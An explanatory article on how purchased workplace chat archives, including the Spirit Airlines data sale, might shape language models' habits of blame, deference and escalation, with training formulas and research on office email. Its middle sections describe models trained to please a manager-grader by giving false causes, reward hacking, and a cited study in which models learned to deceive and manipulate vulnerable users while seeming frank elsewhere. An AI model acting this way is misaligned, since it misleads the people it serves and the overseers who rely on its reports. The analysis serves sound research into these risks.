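# What workplace chat corpora teach language models about blame, deference and escalation

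## What are workplace chat corpora, and why do AI companies buy them?

A workplace chat corpus is a collection of a firm's internal messages (chat, email, support tickets) used as data. Linguists and computer scientists have studied a few such collections since the early 2000s. Since 2025, AI companies have been buying them in large quantities, mostly from firms that have failed, because they want language models that can do office work. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. It can also carry out tasks when it is connected to a mail client, a ticket queue or a code repository, and the industry then calls it an agent.

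Office messages record how people got a job done. They also record who took the blame for a late invoice, who gave in to a manager because of the manager's rank, and who softened bad news to spare a colleague embarrassment. Some writers escalated problems, passing them to someone with more authority, and others hid them. A model trained on such messages might learn these habits along with the skills. No public test appears to follow the whole path from a company's messages to a trained model's conduct at work, so judging whether this happens requires combining evidence about separate steps.

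### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining, which uses by far the most text. The developer splits a very large body of writing into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty, −log p, is 0.69 for a token the model rated at one in two and 4.6 for one it rated at one in a hundred. The formula doesn't reward truth or candour, so if the writer of an email dodged a question, the model scores better by predicting the dodge. In continued pretraining, developers run the same procedure on an existing model with a narrower body of text, such as legal filings or one company's mail.

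After pretraining, a model mainly continues text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to answer prompts by training it to reproduce example replies written by people or other models. In preference training, raters pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. A common method fits a second model that gives each reply a score r, such that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developer then trains the main model to produce replies with higher scores.

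Reinforcement learning (RL) for office work involves less copying. The model acts in a simulated workplace, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring sequences of actions more likely. The simulated workplace is called an RL environment, or an "RL gym" in the industry, and its builders often include real company records.

A disposition here means a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. A model that blames the input for its own failed work, whether it is writing code, booking travel or summarising a contract, has a disposition, whereas one that opens its emails with "just circling back" has picked up a style of wording. An employer can live with the stock phrase but would have good reason to worry about the blame-shifting. Finding that a model trained on office mail sounds like office mail would be unsurprising, and would not show whether the model also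 behaves like the people who wrote the mail.

### Enron and Avocado

The best-known workplace corpus comes from Enron, the Houston energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission obtained employees' email while investigating price manipulation in the western power markets, and put the messages online in 2003 without asking the people who wrote them. Researchers later repaired the files and removed some messages at the request of former employees. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *The Enron Corpus*, counted 619,446 messages from 158 users, many of them senior managers. After they removed duplicates and computer-generated folders, 200,399 messages remained.

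Language models have been trained on Enron's email for years. EleutherAI, a research group that began as a volunteer effort, included it in The Pile, an open training set of 825 gibibytes that Gao and colleagues described in 2020. The group wanted some email in the set and had no other source. It trained GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and the Pythia models on The Pile, and anyone can download them, so models pretrained on real office mail are available to study. But they make a poor test of the mail's influence, because the Enron portion is 0.88 gibibytes, or about 0.14 per cent of the training material even with two passes through it. A model that showed no trace of Enron's office manners might simply have seen too little of the mail, and any trace it did show would more likely come from the other 99.86 per cent of the text.

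The Avocado Research Email Collection is closer to what AI companies buy today. It holds the mail and attachments of 279 accounts at a defunct information technology company, which the compilers call "Avocado" to hide its name. The Linguistic Data Consortium, a University of Pennsylvania body that distributes language data, released it in 2015 under a licence that restricts its use. It is not among The Pile's sources, and its main users have been researchers who study email itself.

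### The market in 2026

AI companies say they want more of this material because the public web holds plenty of finished documents but very little of the back-and-forth that produced them. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news service, gives an example of what buyers hope to find. A ticket records that an employee cannot log in to a website. Engineers argue about the cause in Slack, the office chat program. An email gives the solution, and the code repository holds the change that fixed the fault. Together, these records give someone training an agent a worked example of a routine repair, with all the steps in order.

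The limited supply of public text is another reason for the trade. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, and SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites this forecast as one cause of the trade. Bobby Samuels, who runs the data company Protege, told reporters that the labs have already scraped more or less the whole internet and now need real interactions between people. This is partly a sales pitch, but Protege's turnover suggests that customers believe it. 财联社 put the data deals that the company had handled by mid-August 2026 at $100 million or more, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

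Nick Heiner leads the building of RL environments at Surge AI, which sells training data and environments to AI labs. He told MIT Technology Review that one firm's Slack history can be worth more than another firm's Slack, email and calendars combined if the conversations have variety and depth, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the magazine's article. SmarterArticles adds, from the same interview, that Heiner looks for disagreements and judgement calls. People would probably shift blame, defer and hedge in such exchanges, so a buyer who selects for them may be selecting for those habits too, though nobody has shown that this happens.

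Much of the supply comes from firms that close down startups for a fee. In April 2026 one such firm, SimpleClosure, launched Asset Hub, a sales platform where companies that are closing can license their source code, documents, Slack messages and email. By then it had handled nearly 100 such deals in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, which summarises a Forbes report. heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, working from the same report, puts the total at more than $1 million. If the total was not much more than that, the average seller got a sum near the bottom of the range. By October SimpleClosure had handled more than 150 deals and expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year. Its chief executive, Dori Yona, said that 47 per cent of the company's deals now included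 a sale of code or data. One founder, Keelan Miskell, got roughly $25,000 for the code of a failed crypto startup and was waiting for about $15,000 more for its workspace data.

Offers run higher than these payments. Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote to Max Greenwald, the founder of the AI agent startup Warmly, eight days after Warmly announced its sale to the software company HubSpot. 财联社 reported that Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's Slack messages, code history, project records, files and meeting transcripts. Greenwald turned it down, along with several similar approaches. Data brokers mention even larger sums in unsolicited emails. WIRED reviewed some of these pitches, and Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) gives the range as $350,000 to $1.8 million in one-time fees, with one email mentioning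 a possible $2 million. Because these pitches are advertisements, the figures are better evidence of what brokers think will get a reply than of what anyone has paid.

The buyers include AI labs, vendors that build RL environments for them, and large technology companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX has discussed buying the customer records of defunct startups to train its model Grok. Data from operating companies is harder to get. Meta tried to collect similar material from its own staff but paused the programme after they revolted, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. As a result, the data for sale comes disproportionately from failed firms. Their last months of messages may well contain more bad news and more argument about fault than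 a healthy firm's would, but no one has published a comparison.

### The Spirit Airlines sale

The largest known purchase is also the best documented, because it went through a bankruptcy court. Spirit Airlines, a low-cost US carrier, stopped flying on 2 May 2026, and about 17,000 people lost their jobs. Its estate then auctioned the company's internal records. Google opened at $5 million, according to The Next Web. Mercor bid $5.2 million, then offered $7 million if it could take the raw data and anonymise them itself. Google won on 14 August with a bid of $10 million. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reported that Mercor remained the reserve buyer at $7.5 million. Mercor's conditional offer suggests that anonymising the data may remove something buyers value, or at least that buyers want to control how it is done.

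The schedule attached to the sale agreement is a rare inventory of a large firm's internal records. It lists 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams (the chat program that Spirit's staff used) and 667,563 IT tickets. It also covers 372,585 code changes, board presentations, merger papers, 175,658 employee records and over three million payroll records. The estate held back most of the customer data: 97.5 million customer profiles, some 31 million call recordings and nearly 16 million customer chat sessions. The conversations in the package are therefore overwhelmingly between staff, or between staff and business partners, and contain little of the scripted politeness of customer service.

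Accounts of the volume conflict. SmarterArticles, a self-published blog, gives far higher numbers and attributes them to a court filing released in November.

| Item | August sale schedule, per The Next Web | November filing, per SmarterArticles |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 100 million | about 1.9 billion |
| Teams messages or items | 500 million | 664 million |
| SharePoint and OneDrive files | about 38 million | 91 million |
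| Lines of code | about 30 million | about 30 million |

The email count grows nineteenfold, the Teams count by a third and the code count not at all, which looks more like a change in how email was counted than a bigger archive. For example, counting every recipient's copy of each message would greatly increase the email total without changing the code total. This is a guess, and the later inventory may simply have been more careful. The lower email figure has wider support, and *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) still gave an estimated 100 million emails the day after the court's decision. Even at that figure, the archive holds about 160 times as many emails as the raw Enron collection, in addition to its chat messages.

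Google said from the start that it would receive no personal information, because a third party would first de-identify the records by removing whatever ties them to individuals. The agreement let Google choose the third party and comment on the process, and required Google to pay for the work. It also required the contractor to clean the data "while preserving referential integrity across the data set". This means the links between records must stay intact, so a reader can still follow one person, under a pseudonym, from an email to a ticket to a code change to a payroll entry.

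This clause affects what a model could learn. De-identification removes names and addresses, but it need not remove an apology, a hedge, or a line like "I flagged this on Tuesday and nobody replied". With the links intact, a reader of the data could also see that the same pseudonymous engineer complained bluntly to a teammate in chat and an hour later sent a mild, non-committal email to a director. So de-identification probably preserves the social pattern of the messages. This is an inference from the contract's terms, since nobody outside the sale has examined the processed records.

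The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, the union that represents Spirit's cabin crew, objected in August. *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026) reported that the union's lawyers argued the safeguards protected customers while the contents were "disproportionately employee-facing". The union wanted confidentiality for its members and did not ask the court to stop the sale. Its complaint delayed the completion of the sale until 9 September, according to CWA (2026), and the dispute continued into November. A court-appointed privacy ombudsman recommended approval in October but had looked only at the risks to consumers, not to employees. On 8 October, 121 members of Congress warned both companies that a dataset without names or email addresses is not necessarily anonymous, in a letter quoted in *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data* (Smalley, 2026).

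Under revised terms filed on 9 November, Google agreed to exclude employees' health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents. It also promised not to try to re-identify anyone. An independent reviewer must now check the contractor's assessment of the re-identification risk before the contractor can certify the data. According to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*, the remaining records will stay linked to one another. The flight attendants' union and other unions announced that they were dropping their objections. On 17 November the flight attendants' union filed formal notice of its withdrawal, on the condition that the court's order match the agreed text.

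Of the exclusions, the one covering safety and disciplinary records matters most for blame and escalation. Those files are where an airline formally records who reported a hazard, who was at fault and what followed. Staff presumably discussed many of the same events in email and Teams, and those messages can remain in the package if they pass the cleaning. The remaining training data might therefore contain a lot of informal talk about mistakes and much less of the official process that dealt with them. There is no public information on how thoroughly the contractor will search half a billion chat messages for such discussions.

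Judge Sean Lane approved the sale from the bench on 17 November. A day later, the court had not yet entered the written order, and neither side had confirmed that any data had been transferred, according to EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026).

### The missing comparison

In October 2026, MIT Technology Review noted that no company had released tests comparing training on real-world company data with the alternatives, according to Newsroom America. The obvious alternatives are workplaces invented by a language model and examples written by paid contractors. The labs may have run such tests privately, and their willingness to pay for the data suggests that at least some of them like what they have seen. But this is only evidence that they expect the data to be useful. It doesn't show whether a model trained on Slack archives becomes more evasive or more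 deferential than one trained on invented offices, which a test of usefulness might not measure.

Google has not said which model or product will use Spirit's records, or at what stage of training. Its spokesperson said only that the data "can be helpful in improving our products and AI models". The Next Web argued that the archive is valuable because it shows the chain from ticket to email to code change, not because it supplies bulk text for pretraining. That would suggest a use in RL environments, but Google has not confirmed this.

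## How does a chat log enter training, and what is imitated?

Google doesn't specify the stage of training, which matters because the same messages can teach a model different things depending on where in training a developer uses them. In some kinds of training the model learns to reproduce the employees' words, while in others it only receives the messages as input and a grader's scores determine what it learns.

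An invented thread illustrates the differences. A shop's order page fails at eight one morning, and the client writes to the software firm that runs it, "Orders have been down since 8. What's going on?" The engineer on duty tells her manager that her untested settings change caused the fault, and asks whether to tell the head of operations. The manager replies, "No need to take this upstairs. Tell them it's the hosting provider." The engineer answers, "OK, will do" and writes to the client, "Looks like there may be an issue on our hosting provider's side. We're on it." The client thanks her for the quick reply.

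In these six messages, an engineer makes an honest admission and tries to escalate, but a manager blocks the escalation. She then defers and shifts the blame, hedging with "looks like" and "may be" although she knows exactly what went wrong.

### Next-token training on the whole thread

Suppose the developer joins the messages into one file, in order of time and with each writer's role in front, and uses it for pretraining or continued pretraining. The loss for the file is

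`L = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x_<t)`

where x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, and p is the probability the model gave to that token. The sum runs over the whole file, so every speaker's words are targets. The model lowers its loss by predicting the engineer's confession, and lowers it again by predicting the manager's instruction to hide the confession from the client.

A token changes the model more when the model considered it less likely. The model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the token that actually came next, and its slope with respect to that token's score is p − 1. If the model gave "OK" a probability of 0.9 after the manager's instruction, training pushes that token's score up with a strength of 0.1. If the engineer had written "No" and the model had given that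 a probability of 0.05, the strength would be 0.95. A single refusal therefore changes the model more than a single act of compliance, but an office archive probably contains far more compliance. Over many threads, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so if engineers in the archive give in to their managers nine times in ten, the best prediction gives compliance a probability of 0.9.

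A model trained this way could learn all the habits in the thread, but as expectations about who does what. It would expect engineers to confess to managers, managers to keep bad news from clients, and clients to thank people who reply quickly. A person who has read a thousand such threads also has these expectations, and may behave quite differently from the people in them. The expectations affect the model's conduct only if it draws on them when it speaks as the assistant. Which of the speakers, if any, the assistant would come to resemble is a separate question.

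How the developer divides chats into files also affects what the model learns. If the client's channel and the engineer's private messages are in separate files, the message about the hosting provider looks like an ordinary fault report. The model can then learn that firms often mention their hosting provider during an outage, but it can't learn that this engineer was covering for herself. The Spirit Airlines agreement preserves the links between records, so Google could reassemble such conversations. Longer messages also contribute more to the loss, which is a sum over tokens. "OK, will do" adds only a handful of tokens, while a formal incident report adds hundreds.

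### Fine-tuning on one person's replies

In SFT the developer chooses whose words the model should reproduce. A mask added to the formula does this:

`L = −Σ_t m_t log p(x_t | x_<t)`

The mask m_t is 1 for tokens in the chosen replies and 0 everywhere else. The other messages stay in the model's context but no longer count as targets. If the developer chooses the engineer's replies, they train the model to confess to a manager, ask about escalation, give in, and mislead a client. The manager's replies would train it to tell a subordinate to shift the blame. A developer could also keep only the confession from the engineer's replies, so that the same thread would train the model to be candid.

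SFT usually puts the chosen replies in the assistant's turns, so they shape the model's conduct more directly than in next-token training. *DoppelBot*, a public recipe from the cloud computing company Modal, does this with real Slack messages. Modal fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on its own chief executive's messages. A script collects messages from a workspace's public channels and divides each thread into stretches by the target person and by everyone else. An instruction identifies the model as this person, an employee at a fast-growing startup. The colleagues' messages then fill the user's turns, and the target person's replies fill the assistant's.

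Early versions of Modal's bot gave very short answers because most Slack messages are short. Modal fixed this by setting a minimum length for the target person's messages. This sensible fix could also change which social habits remain in the data. In the invented thread, the length filter would probably remove "OK, will do" and keep the longer message that blames the hosting provider. The restriction to public channels would remove the engineer's private confession. The remaining examples would show a confident, helpful employee dealing with a supplier problem, with no sign of deference or deceit.

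In the best-known experiment of this kind, Ross Lazerowitz fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 on 140,000 of his own Slack messages. When he asked the model to write 500 words about prompt engineering for a blog, its entire output was "Sure, I shall work on that in the morning". Willison's *Fine-tuning GPT3.5-turbo based on 140k slack messages* gives the cost as $83.20 for 10,399,747 tokens. That is about 74 tokens per message, which is long for Slack, so the count probably includes surrounding conversation or repeated passes through the data.

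The model's promise to write the piece in the morning is a sensible prediction of the next message. When somebody on Slack asks a colleague for 500 words, the colleague often replies with a promise and writes the piece later in another program. The Slack archive holds the request and the promise but not the finished post. Fine-tuning taught the model to answer as Lazerowitz did in chat, where he presumably said he would get to things. He may well have kept his promises, but a chat model with no scheduled task does nothing in the morning, so the same promise is false when the model makes it.

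One reply is very little evidence that the model had learned to procrastinate. Willison does not report how often the model made such promises or compare it with GPT-3.5 Turbo before the fine-tune. Someone could test this by giving both versions a few hundred requests, some as chat messages and some as tasks with a text editor and a deadline. If the tuned model made promises only in chat, it would have picked up a chat convention. If it also put off work that it had the tools to do, that would begin to suggest a disposition to procrastinate. The anecdote does show that fine-tuning on chat can lead a model to answer a request with what a colleague would type back instead of doing the work.

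### The thread inside an RL environment

An RL environment comes with tasks, each made up of a prompt and a grader. The grader may be a fixed test or another language model with a list of criteria, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for Epoch AI.

To make a task from the outage, a builder could restore the firm's inboxes to the moment after the manager's instruction and ask the model to answer the client from the engineer's account. The model makes several attempts, and the grader gives attempt i a reward r_i. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the others in the group:

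`A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)`

Apart from some clipping and scaling that keep the updates stable, training then lowers

`L = −Σ_i A_i Σ_t m_t log p(y_i,t | everything before it)`

where y_i,t is the token at position t of attempt i. The mask is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for everything it read, so the employees' messages carry no loss. The formula looks much like the one for SFT. The difference is that the model supplies the words itself, and A_i can be negative, in which case training makes those words less likely.

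In Surge AI's *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) simulated an online seller of computer parts, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools, and trained the open-weight model GLM 4.6 to do its customer support. The model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks. A language model judged each final response against criteria that experts had written, and the reward was the share of criteria met. After one pass through the tasks, the model fully solved 36.76 per cent of 150 held-out tasks, up from 25.37 per cent. It also improved on tests from outside the simulation, including a retail customer service test, where its score rose from 68.7 to 76.1 per cent.

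The training also changed how the model wrote. In an email about a shipment, the original model's phrasing was inconsistent and gave the customer no clear guidance. The trained model gave the order reference, the expected delivery window and the customer's next steps. It learned to do this from the reward, since annotators had made up the company's records and RL had no employee's email to copy. So training in one simulated office can produce working habits that carry over to other settings. Mehta and colleagues didn't measure deference or blame, so their results don't show whether bad habits carry over as easily as good ones.

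Their reward formula can give a high score to a reply that isn't candid. If a task has five criteria, a reply that meets four but gives the client a false cause still scores 0.8. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that do office work, lists a method called CompoWorld that gives more weight to criteria that fewer attempts in a group have met. Honesty about the cause would then count for more if most attempts avoided it, provided that someone had written honesty into the criteria.

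### A grader that rewards a satisfied manager

Now suppose the builder replaces the list of criteria with a language model playing a manager, who rates how happy he is with how the engineer handled the client. The table gives invented scores for four attempts at the outage task. For comparison, the last two columns come from a grader that checks only whether the client learns the true cause.

| Attempt | Manager's rating | A_i | True cause given | A_i |
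|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the untested change | 0.2 | −1.57 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Blames the hosting provider | 0.9 | +1.18 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Mentions "some instability" | 0.7 | +0.39 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Objects to the manager, then sends a vague reply | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training on the manager's ratings makes the false explanation more likely and the admission less likely, and it doesn't directly affect the objection. Over thousands of such tasks, the model could learn to please whoever is in charge, even though it never practised reproducing an employee's sentence. The builder could replace the whole Slack archive with an invented office and get the same result, as long as the manager's preferences stayed the same. With the other grader's ratings, the same thread trains the model to tell the client the truth.

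Experiments with simulated users provide some evidence for this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used RL to train models on simulated user feedback equivalent to a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. This suggests that an office agent could also learn to flatter one kind of manager while appearing frank in a test with another. The models date from 2024 and the raters were customers, not bosses, but the incentive is the same as in the table.

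Builders know that models exploit graders, which they call reward hacking. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named preventing it as a top priority, and one researcher said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved". That standard is clear for a spreadsheet, but in the outage task it depends on whether "solved" means a calm client, a contented manager or a client who knows what happened. If the builder wanted a contented manager, the model that blames the hosting provider is not reward hacking, because it is doing what the builder intended.

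The employees' habits can still influence RL, even though no loss is computed on their words. Some graders compare the model's work with a reference solution. If a builder uses the engineer's real message as the reference, the grader will favour replies that blame the hosting provider, and RL will indirectly train the model to imitate the engineer. A real archive could also shape the simulated colleagues. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes an earlier test environment, TheAgentCompany, which has a chat program and language models that play the staff. If a builder modelled such characters on a firm where managers ignored warnings, an agent might learn that escalation takes time and brings no reward. Both paths are inferences from how environments work, and neither source reports that anyone has built one this way from purchased messages.

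Earlier training matters as well, because RL can only strengthen behaviour that appears among the model's attempts. If a model blames a supplier in 1 per cent of its attempts, a group of 16 has about a 15 per cent chance of including such a reply. At 10 per cent, the chance is about 81 per cent. Continued pretraining on office mail could raise the starting rate, and RL with a careless grader could then make these replies more common. Testing each stage separately might show only a small effect from either.

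### The thread in the prompt

A firm can also use the thread without training a model on it. It might give an agent access to old messages and ask it to answer the client's next question about the outage. The program puts the thread into the prompt, and the model samples a reply y from p(y | thread, request) with its weights unchanged.

A model given a chat thread in its prompt may still reply in the office's style. It can copy the engineer's hedged tone or treat "No need to take this upstairs" as a standing instruction. If the prompt contains only the client's channel, the model may repeat the story about the hosting provider because nothing in the text contradicts it. If the prompt also includes the private messages, the model has enough information to recognize the story as a lie, though it might repeat it anyway. These effects end when the thread leaves the prompt, unless the firm stores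 the agent's conversations and someone later trains a model on them.

An agent's behaviour at work can be hard to attribute to purchased training data. An agent that covers for its manager may have learned to do so in training, or it may have just read a thread of forty messages in which everyone else covered for the manager. Running the same model on the same request with and without the thread would help separate the two explanations.

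### What buyers and vendors disclose

Buyers and vendors mention RL environments more than any other use. Surge AI buys company data to build them, according to Newsroom America. SimpleClosure lists builders of RL environments among its buyers, along with AI labs and other technology companies. TechSpot reports that these environments rely on detailed records of how people at real companies communicate and make decisions. Another vendor, micro1, sells AI labs a mock holding company called Roots, in which agents practise financial work and manage complicated calendars. The head of micro1, Ali Ansari, told Forbes that labs need the noise of real workplaces "to accurately test models", in an excerpt reproduced in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. His comment was about testing, which does not by itself train a model.

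Simulation builders have a good technical reason to use real archives. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that two well-known simulated companies, TheAgentCompany and Enterprise Ops-Gym, contain only the systems and data that their tasks need. They have no operational history, and their employees don't have different views of events. In the invented outage, the client and the engineer believe different things about the cause, and the manager wants to keep it that way. An agent can't learn to handle such a situation, well or badly, in an office where everybody has the same information.

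But labs can use an "RL environment" for more than RL. One startup employee told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarking by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Labs also use environments for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they keep the attempts that the grader marks as successful and train a model to imitate them. These attempts may be the model's own or another model's. One founder said that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer SFT because large-scale RL is hard to set up. A lab that buys a Slack archive for an environment could also use the raw messages for continued pretraining, if its licence allows it.

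The sales material doesn't specify how chat logs would enter training. SimpleClosure says that connected records from several tools help buyers see "how work moved from idea to final output", and it promises to remove personal information, but it doesn't name a stage of training. *Work Agents* distinguishes corpora, which supply knowledge, from trajectories, which show how actions affect the progress of a task. A linked archive of this sort could serve as either. The court notice on the Spirit sale is just as broad. According to Law360's *Google To Pay $10M For Spirit Airlines Data To Help AI Models*, it mentions large language models and other products, which would cover every way of changing a model's weights.

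An outsider can't judge what a model might have learned about blame or deference without knowing whose messages served as targets, which messages the developer filtered out, and what the graders rewarded. None of these vendors or buyers has given such details for purchased workplace data. Some vendors may not have them. Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers used the company's environments to generate example runs and how much they used them for RL, and the founder thought it would be "pretty hard to answer".

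## What do workplace messages record about blame, deference and escalation?

At any stage of training, a model can learn from a chat log only the habits that the messages contain. Linguists have measured some of these habits in real office email, nearly always Enron's, and the evidence on hedging and deferential wording is fairly good. Blame and escalation are harder to count in a log, so most of what researchers know about them comes from interviews and laboratory experiments. All of this research studies people and their writing, and none of it tests what a model would do after training on the messages.

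### Face and politeness

The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in the 1950s and 1960s that people in conversation protect their "face", the self-image they want others to uphold, and usually help to protect other people's as well. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson turned this idea into a theory of politeness, best known from their book of 1987. In their account, many ordinary acts threaten somebody's face. A request implies that the speaker has a claim on the hearer's time, and a correction implies that the hearer got something wrong. Brown and Levinson wrote the weight of such a threat as a sum:

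`W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R`

D is the social distance between the speaker S and the hearer H, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act. The terms have no units, so the formula can't produce a measurement. It predicts that people word things more carefully as any of the three rises.

Suppose an engineer wants someone to check a repair before noon. She might write to a trainee, "Check this before noon, please." She might write to the head of operations, "Sorry to trouble you. If you happen to have ten minutes this morning, could you possibly look over the fix?" The repair is the same and she may know both people equally well, but the head of operations has power over her. The extra words in her message to him add almost no information about the repair. She uses them to apologize for imposing on him and, with "if you happen to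 have", to offer him an excuse to refuse.

Brown and Levinson also ranked a speaker's options from the bluntest to the most cautious. She can speak plainly, add signs of friendliness, add signs of respect, drop a hint that she could later deny, or keep quiet. An archive preserves the first four, though a reader needs to know the background to recognise a hint. If she keeps quiet, there is no message to archive. The theory therefore implies that the most threatening news, such as telling a director that his project is failing, is the most likely to be absent from the data.

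### Rank in Enron's email

Enron's email suits research on rank because the company's organisation charts show who reported to whom. In *Phrases that signal workplace hierarchy* (2012), Eric Gilbert, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, used it to find phrases that indicate whether a message was sent to a superior or a subordinate. According to Georgia Tech's *Email Language Tips Off Work Hierarchy* (2012), he removed phrases peculiar to Enron and discarded all mail after 1 May 2001, several months before the formal investigation began. The strongest signs of a message to a superior included "thought you would" and "the ability to", while those of a message to a subordinate included "have you been" and "you gave".

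In NPR's *Researcher Decodes Workplace Rank From Emails* (2012), Gilbert explained that phrases like "thought you would" and "that we might" let a subordinate suggest something without committing to it. Bosses favoured "let's discuss", which is more definite. "Weekend" also indicated a message to a superior, because people told their bosses that they could take calls then. But the top five phrases in messages to superiors also included "kitchen", and the top five in messages to subordinates included "title", neither of which has an obvious link to deference. The lists probably reflect both politeness and the topics that people of different ranks happened to write about.

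Bramsen, Patel and colleagues (2011), in *Extracting Social Power Relationships from Natural Language*, trained a program to tell mail sent up the hierarchy from mail sent down it. "Let me know if you need anything" is typical of upward mail, and "Read this over and give me a call" is typical of downward mail. They tested the program on authors whose mail it had not seen, so it couldn't succeed by recognising individuals. It was right 78.1 per cent of the time when both directions counted equally, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the actual data, however, 74 per cent of the sender-recipient pairs were upward, so always answering "upward" would have been right that often. The program scored 77.2 per cent on that uneven mix, which is only about two more correct pairs in a test of about 57.

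A larger study, *Predicting Power Relations between Participants in Written Dialog from a Single Thread* (Prabhakaran and Rambow, 2014), examined how conversations unfold as well as their wording. The researchers compared the two members of every boss-and-subordinate pair in 36,196 Enron threads, which had about three emails each. They defined "overt displays of power" as sentences, mostly requests, that put extra constraints on the reply.

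| Average within a thread | Subordinates | Superiors |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients per email | 21 | 43 |
| Sentences that give information | 78% | 72% |
| Sentences that request action | 2% | 4% |
| Sentences with overt displays of power | 3% | 6% |
| Threads in which this person wrote first | 45% | 56% |
| Messages with a request that got no reply | 12% | 15% |

Bosses tend to ask and subordinates to report, but the differences are modest. Even a short thread contains some evidence of rank. A program that used the words and the thread structure identified the superior in 73.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 55.0 per cent for always choosing the person who wrote first.

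### Hedging, and what it might mean

Counting words like "maybe" is a crude way to measure hedging, since the same word can have different meanings. In *Author Commitment and Social Power*, Prabhakaran, Ganeshkumar and Rambow used a program that labels how firmly a writer commits to each statement. "John will submit the report" is a committed belief, "John may submit the report" a non-committed one, and "Sara says John will submit the report" a reported one. For messages of equal length, Enron's subordinates wrote 48 per cent more non-committed beliefs and 65 per cent more reported beliefs than their superiors. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they wrote committed beliefs.

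Some firm statements, such as "I will check" and "I will attend", were typical of subordinates, who hedged more about what was true but readily committed themselves to tasks. These are relative differences in fairly rare kinds of sentence. When Prabhakaran and colleagues added the labels to a program that predicts who is the boss, its accuracy rose only from 70.2 to 70.8 per cent.

Reporting someone else's belief can be a way to avoid blame as well as to defer. If a writer says "Sara says John will submit the report" and John doesn't, the writer can point out that Sara said he would. But a subordinate who gathers information for a boss will also write "Sara says" often, without meaning to protect himself. Hedges are ambiguous in the same way, because junior staff may hedge only because they know less. The labels record how committed a writer is to a claim, but not whether the writer was being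 polite, evasive or unsure.

Bregolin (2024), in *Vertical Information Transmission in Organizations*, examined 82,173 work emails from 1,130 Enron employees and found that emails to superiors were more precise than emails to subordinates, which is evidence against the idea that subordinates hide behind vague language. He measured precision by asking GPT-3.5 to rate how technical each email was and by counting the dictionary meanings of its words. The finding is compatible with subordinates hedging, since "Unit 4 may trip above 60 hertz" is both precise and hedged. Enron employees seem to have given their managers plenty of detail while being careful about how far they vouched for it.

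Social distance, another term in Brown and Levinson's sum, is also linked to formality in the same archive. Peterson, Hohensee and Xia (2011), in *Email Formality in the Workplace*, trained a program on 400 hand-labelled emails to separate formal from informal ones. It classed 56.0 per cent of personal emails as informal, but only 21.3 per cent of business emails. Between colleagues, the informal share was 24.4 per cent when one had sent the other ten emails or fewer, and 37.5 per cent when one had sent the other more than a hundred. Peterson and colleagues concluded that the politeness model largely holds at Enron.

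### Deference between equals

*Appeasing Equals* (Fragale, Sumanth and colleagues, 2012) examined how people of equal rank treat each other, which studies that compare only bosses and subordinates can't show. It used 322 emails from 21 people in the Enron division that traded power in the western United States. Two coders who did not know the study's purpose counted hedges and disclaimers, such as "This may be a bad idea, but", and rated how polite, formal, agreeable and unassertive each message was.

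Both junior and senior staff wrote more deferential emails to their peers than to people above or below them. Fragale and colleagues attribute this to competition. An analyst is no threat to a vice president, and their job titles settle who ranks higher. Two analysts may want the same promotion, so each has reason to signal that they aren't trying to outrank the other. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for requests for help and personal chat. They found it again in emails supplied by professionals from other organisations, where it was strongest among people who were anxious to keep their status.

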